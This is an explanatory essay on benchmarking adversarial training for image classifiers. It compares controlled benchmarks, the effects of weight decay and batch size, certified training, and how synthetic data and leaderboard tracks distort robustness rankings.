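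Pan and Yao rewrote more than twenty methods in a single codebase. For CIFAR-10, they trained a ResNet-18 with each method for 100 epochs, using the same batch size, optimiser, learning-rate schedule, crops and flips. They chose the final checkpoint with 1,000 held-out training images, repeated every run with three random seeds, and reported training time and peak memory alongside accuracy. These are some of the results:

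| Method | Attack during training | Robust accuracy | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | Multi-step | 44.33 ± 0.08% | 116 minutes |
| PGD with weight averaging | Multi-step | 50.49 ± 0.15% | 117 minutes |
| NuAT | Single-step | 50.10 ± 0.18% | 49 minutes |
| LIET | Single-step | 49.99 ± 0.15% | 43 minutes |
| FGSM-PGI | Single-step | 49.89 ± 0.08% | 44 minutes |
| FGSM-RS-CS | Single-step | 48.64 ± 0.38% | 30 minutes |
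| ELLE | Single-step | 32.46 ± 25.27% | 49 minutes |

The best single-step methods come within 0.6 points of the best multi-step result and take about 40% as long. This conclusion depends on which PGD row is the baseline. Pan and Yao write that they applied weight averaging to every method, but they list PGD both with and without it, and the two results differ by 6.16 points. Of the other 19 methods, 15 beat PGD without weight averaging and none beats PGD with it.

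The repeated runs also matter. ELLE's large spread is consistent with two runs scoring about 47% and the third collapsing to about 3%, so a single run would probably have made ELLE look either respectable or useless. Repeating runs on one dataset is still not enough, because NuAT has the second-highest robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 but the lowest on both CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet.

The ban and the shared settings remove differences in data, schedule and network, so the training method is the main explanation for any gap in results. The benchmark cannot rank architectures, because every method trains the same network.

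NAS-RobBench-201 keeps the training method fixed and varies the architecture across 6,466 networks. Each trains for 50 epochs against a seven-step attack, with three seeds and no added images. *Robust NAS under adversarial training* also compares its rankings with those from an earlier benchmark that gave the same networks ordinary training. It uses Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. Robust accuracy after adversarial training has a correlation of 0.97 with ordinary accuracy after ordinary training, but only 0.38 with robust accuracy after ordinary training. Noise may explain part of the low figure, because ordinarily trained networks give few correct answers under an attack of 8/255, which leaves little to rank them by. Even so, a ranking of architectures under one kind of training can be a poor guide to their ranking under another.

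### Ordinary models as reference points

Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, keeps every robust model and adds ordinary models for comparison. Papers on robustness usually report accuracy on unaltered images, but seldom what a network without adversarial training achieves. Readers therefore cannot tell how much accuracy the defence cost. Bunzel took 186 models from four RobustBench tables and compared their accuracy on unaltered images with that of several ordinary models. The mean differences, in percentage points, were as follows:

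| RobustBench table | Best ordinary model | Best up to the same year | Same or similar architecture |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | −12.01 | −11.92 | −7.59 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | −7.71 | −7.70 | −3.50 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ | −29.47 | −29.40 | −17.47 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ | −17.88 | −17.76 | −8.52 |

Matching the architecture shrinks the first gap by more than a third, so part of that gap exists because the best ordinary models use better networks. Matching the year changes little, since the best ordinary CIFAR-10 model dates from 2020.

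The architecture matches are often rough. For 94 of the 184 models with a match, Bunzel found no published result for the exact network and used a related one. WideResNet-70-16, for instance, is compared with the 95.34% of WideResNet-40-8, so it has an easier target than the much smaller WideResNet-28-10, which is compared with its own 96.0%.

Bunzel also tried to match models by their use of data, relying on a flag from Papers with Code, a website that collects published results. This did not work well on ImageNet, because the flag evidently misses some pre-training. The best ordinary model scores 91.0% whether or not one excludes models flagged as using extra data, but the model Bunzel names for that score, CoCa, was trained on billions of web images.

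Bunzel's statement that 26.5% of the robust CIFAR-10 models under ℓ∞ use additional data has a similar problem. The figure matches the 26 of 98 models that have a tick in the leaderboard's "Extra data" column. Another 22 models have a cross but used synthetic images, and counting them brings the total to 48 models, or 49%. On CIFAR-100, Bunzel reports 23.7%, but half of the 38 models used synthetic images, outside data or pre-training.

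Synthetic images also affect the accuracy gaps. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, a million synthetic images raised a WideResNet-28-10's accuracy on unaltered images from 84.55% to 91.13%. Measured against the 96.0% reference, the accuracy apparently lost to robustness falls from 11.45 points to 4.87. An ordinary network might also gain some of that improvement, so a fair reference would be trained on the same synthetic images.

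VanillaBench takes little compute because it needs no new training. It helps someone decide whether to adopt a robust model, but it does not help determine which of two architectures is more robust.

### Fixed training steps

A research team can control for data in its own experiments without waiting for a leaderboard to change its rules. One simple way is to fix the epoch length, as Wang and colleagues do. At a batch size of 512, their epoch always has about 98 weight updates, so they can compare runs with and without synthetic images at the same training length. If an epoch were one pass through all the training images, adding a million synthetic images would make it 21 times as long.

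The control works only if the batch size and number of epochs stay the same. An epoch has about 390 updates at a batch size of 128 but 24 at 2,048. The best batch size also depends on the data. With five million synthetic images, Wang and colleagues found that robust accuracy rose steadily from 63.90% at a batch size of 128 to 65.50% at 2,048.

*Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* (Pang, Yang and colleagues, 2020) found that larger batches lowered robust accuracy when models were trained without synthetic images. A WideResNet-34-10 scored 56.60% under ten-step PGD when trained with a batch size of 128 and 50.17% with 512. Raising the learning rate in proportion to the batch size recovered most of the loss, giving 55.49%. A rule that set one batch size for all models could therefore favour those trained with synthetic images or those trained without them, depending on the size.

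### Weight decay and other overlooked settings

Tianyu Pang and colleagues compared 21 published implementations of adversarial training on CIFAR-10 to see how consistent their settings were. Training lasted between 30 and 300 epochs, batch sizes ranged from 32 to 256, and weight decay was 0.0001, 0.0002 or 0.0005. Pang also co-wrote the paper by Wang and colleagues.

Weight decay turned out to matter most. With plain adversarial training, a WideResNet-34-10 had a robust accuracy of 46.43% at the smallest value and 52.19% at the largest. Accuracy on unaltered images stayed within 0.3 points, so nobody looking only at that number would have noticed a problem. Pang and colleagues trained the same network with TRADES as well:

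| Weight decay | Plain adversarial training | TRADES |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0002 | 48.72% | 50.94% |
| 0.0005 | 52.19% | 53.83% |

When both methods use the same weight decay, either 0.0002 or 0.0005, TRADES beats plain adversarial training by 2.22 points at one setting and 1.64 at the other. But plain adversarial training at 0.0005 beats TRADES at 0.0002 by 1.25 points. In slides for a conference talk, Pang and colleagues use this to explain why three papers disagree. The original TRADES paper used 0.0002 for both methods and found TRADES better. Rice and colleagues used 0.0005 for plain adversarial training and 0.0002 for TRADES, and found plain adversarial training better. Gowal and colleagues used 0.0005 for both and found TRADES better. Early stopping was therefore only part of the reason that plain adversarial training caught up with TRADES in the experiments of Rice and colleagues.

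Pang and colleagues recommend a standard recipe with a weight decay of 0.0005 and a batch size of 128. Such advice can go out of date. In later experiments with synthetic images, a batch size of 2,048, 16 times as large, worked better.

Even shared settings do not suit every method equally well. Pang and colleagues got 48.51% robust accuracy from a ResNet-18 with plain PGD training and no weight averaging, over four points more than the corresponding result in the FastAT Benchmark. The experiments differ in their learning-rate schedules, among other things, and the FastAT settings may suit this method badly.

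### Equal tuning

Researchers can tune each method with similar care instead of giving every method the same settings. Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2024) did this in *CTBENCH* for certified training, which trains a network so that a separate program, the verifier, can prove its answers robust. Earlier papers had often quoted scores for rival methods instead of retraining those methods, even though the verifiers and computing budgets differed.

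The oldest method in the comparison is interval bound propagation (IBP). It takes the range of values each pixel could have under attack and calculates the range of values every layer could produce. If the correct class has the highest score throughout the final range, this proves that no such attack can change the answer. The ranges tend to be much too wide, so newer methods combine them with ordinary attacks to estimate the worst case more closely.

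Mao and colleagues implemented six certified methods in one codebase, used one network design and one verifier for all of them, and searched for good settings for each. They also corrected errors in how earlier code handled batch normalisation, a step that rescales a layer's values using statistics from the current batch. Most of the old methods improved more than the new ones:

| Certified accuracy | IBP, published | IBP, retrained | MTL-IBP, published | MTL-IBP, retrained |
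|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 52.85% | 55.99% | 63.24% | 64.41% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 34.97% | 35.28% | 35.44% | 35.41% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 17.87% | 19.82% | 26.09% | 27.73% |

MTL-IBP, the most recent of the six, keeps a large lead at 2/255, though it shrinks from 10.39 points to 8.42. At 8/255, its lead falls from 0.47 points to 0.13. Some ranks also change after retraining. On TinyImageNet, the 2020 method CROWN-IBP rises from fifth to third.

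The same problem exists outside robustness research. *Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms* (2023) argues that uncontrolled changes between papers produce baselines that "tend to be much too weak". Its benchmark measures how long each algorithm takes to reach a target error on fixed hardware, and requires care in defining the range of settings each algorithm may search.

Equal tuning removes an advantage that new methods usually have, but it takes more compute than shared settings because every method needs a search. Researchers can also disagree about what counts as equal, since one method may have two settings to tune and another six.

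### Disclosure and a rearranged leaderboard

Even if Pan and colleagues are wrong about overlap with the test set, the transparency they call for would let readers compare models trained under similar conditions.

The table below regroups ten CIFAR-10 rows from RobustBench by the source and amount of added images. The training details come mainly from a comparison by Wang and colleagues. A question mark means neither the leaderboard nor the experiments described so far give the value. Every generator was trained only on CIFAR-10's training set.

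| Added images | Generator and its training data | Rank | Network | Parameters | Epochs | Batch size | Seeds | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 47 | WideResNet-70-16 | 267 million | 200 | 512 | ? | 57.14% |
| None | None | 56 | WideResNet-34-10 | 46 million | 200 | 128 | ? | 56.17% |
| 500,000 photographs | None | 11 | WideResNet-70-16 | 267 million | 800 | ? | ? | 66.56% |
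| 1 million synthetic | DDPM, CIFAR-10 | 17 | WideResNet-70-16 | 267 million | 800 | 1,024 | ? | 64.20% |
| 1 million synthetic | DDPM, CIFAR-10 | 29 | WideResNet-28-10 | 36 million | 800 | 1,024 | ? | 60.73% |
| 100 million synthetic | DDPM, CIFAR-10 | 12 | WideResNet-70-16 | 267 million | 2,000 | 1,024 | ? | 66.10% |
| 100 million synthetic | DDPM, CIFAR-10 | 19 | WideResNet-28-10 | 36 million | 2,000 | 1,024 | ? | 63.38% |
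| 100 million synthetic | DDPM, CIFAR-10 | 37 | PreActResNet-18 | 11 million | 2,000 | ? | ? | 58.50% |
| 50 million synthetic | EDM, CIFAR-10 | 5 | WideResNet-70-16 | 267 million | 2,000 | 1,024 | ? | 70.69% |
| 20 million synthetic | EDM, CIFAR-10 | 10 | WideResNet-28-10 | 36 million | 2,400 | 2,048 | ? | 67.31% |

In the official order, the tenth-place WideResNet-28-10 ranks above four WideResNet-70-16s. When the two EDM rows form their own group, it ranks below the only WideResNet-70-16 trained on images from the same generator. The 47th-place WideResNet-70-16 ranks below all three WideResNet-28-10s and the PreActResNet-18 in the official order, but it ranks first in the group trained without added images.

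These ten rows contain 32 pairs of networks that differ in size, and the smaller network ranks higher in 11 of them. Only six of the pairs fall within a group, and in all six the larger network ranks higher.

Grouping also gives a much more consistent estimate of the gain from using the larger network. Across all pairings of a WideResNet-70-16 with a WideResNet-28-10 in the table, the difference ranges from −10.17 to +9.96 points. Within groups, it is 3.47, 2.72 and 3.38 points.

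The groups are still not perfectly matched. The two EDM rows differ in image count, epochs and batch size, and the two networks without added images used different training methods. The batch size column matters because epoch counts alone can be misleading. Counting repeats, the model in 56th place processed 10 million images in about 78,000 weight updates, while the model in tenth processed 120 million in about 59,000.

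Sorting by the number of synthetic images alone would also be a mistake. The WideResNet-70-16 trained on 50 million EDM images beats the one trained on 100 million DDPM images by 4.59 points, although both used 2,000 epochs and the same batch size.

The column for seeds is empty, so readers cannot tell how much any of these scores depends on chance.

### Does a ban exclude too much?

Banning synthetic images would rule out the most effective known way to raise robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. Adding a million synthetic images raises the robust accuracy of a WideResNet-28-10 by about nine points, a larger difference than that between most of the methods in the FastAT Benchmark. A table with this ban would leave out all the best classifiers, so it would be of little use to someone who needs a robust one.

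Pan and Yao defend the ban because they want to measure the training method's contribution, and the best achievable score is irrelevant to that. Another table could list the strongest models.

The ban on synthetic images is harder to defend if readers use the results to predict which design will do best with them. CutMix, for example, no longer helps a WideResNet-28-10 when it is trained with a million synthetic images, and redesigned networks usually lose part of their lead.

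A compromise would be to give every team the same synthetic images, for example a million from EDM, and the same number of epochs. Every team would then benefit from synthetic data, and neither the generator nor the number of images could explain a difference in score. Teams would still need to tune their settings, and the results might not hold for larger sets of images.

### The cost of retraining

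Matched tables require somebody to retrain the old networks. This is practical for small networks. The training times that Pan and Yao report add up to about 52 hours for all 21 CIFAR-10 methods with three seeds each.

Models near the top of the leaderboard take far more compute to train. One run of Wang and colleagues' WideResNet-70-16 took roughly 2,700 processor-hours on A100s, so training ten architectures of that size with three seeds each would take about 81,000. All of NAS-RobBench-201 took 107,000 processor-hours, on much slower processors.

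A smaller test would still be informative. At the speed Wang and colleagues report, training a WideResNet-28-10 for 400 epochs takes 23 hours on four A100s. Training ten architectures with similar compute needs three times each, using a million synthetic images, would take about as much compute as one run of the large network. The most promising ones could then be trained for longer, because short runs understate how much large image sets can help. A team without enough compute for even this can compare its network with a published scaling curve.

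*MLPerf Training Benchmark* (2019), which concerns the speed of training systems, has two rules meant to help teams with less computing power. It limits which settings teams may tune, so that those unable to run large searches are not at a disadvantage. It also allows "hyperparameter borrowing", in which a team that has seen the submissions may adopt another's settings for a benchmark and resubmit its own result, provided that it changes nothing else. A robustness leaderboard with such a rule would let anyone resubmit an old defence with a newer weight decay or schedule, and might have ended the confusion over TRADES sooner.

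### Can teams game separate tracks?

Robustness leaderboards could be divided into tracks, as *USB* (2021) does for object detection. *USB* sorts entries by length of training and puts anything above 300 epochs into a "Freestyle" category. It also restricts which datasets teams may use for pre-training and how finely they may search for settings such as the learning rate. Robustness leaderboards could have separate tracks for no added images, up to a million synthetic images, and more than a million.

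Teams have an incentive to exploit whatever any such boundary leaves out. Wang and colleagues sensibly kept the best fifth of five million generated images for their research, but in a track limited to one million images, another team could generate a billion and keep the best thousandth. A limit on images would also let teams train for longer or use a generator trained on outside photographs, and either can add several points.

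The organisers could close these gaps by counting images before selection, limiting the total number processed in training, and asking what data each trained component used. But every extra condition splits the table further, and the rearranged table above already has a group with only one model, which leaves nothing to compare it with. A shared file of images avoids most of this, because there are no limits on generation or selection to exploit.

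Disclosure requires the least effort of these proposals and would not exclude any model. However, it would not make up for missing experiments, and the organisers cannot verify most of what teams disclose by examining a network's weights. They could ask teams to publish their synthetic images along with the model, so that others could at least count the images, look for copies of test photographs and train a rival network on the same set.
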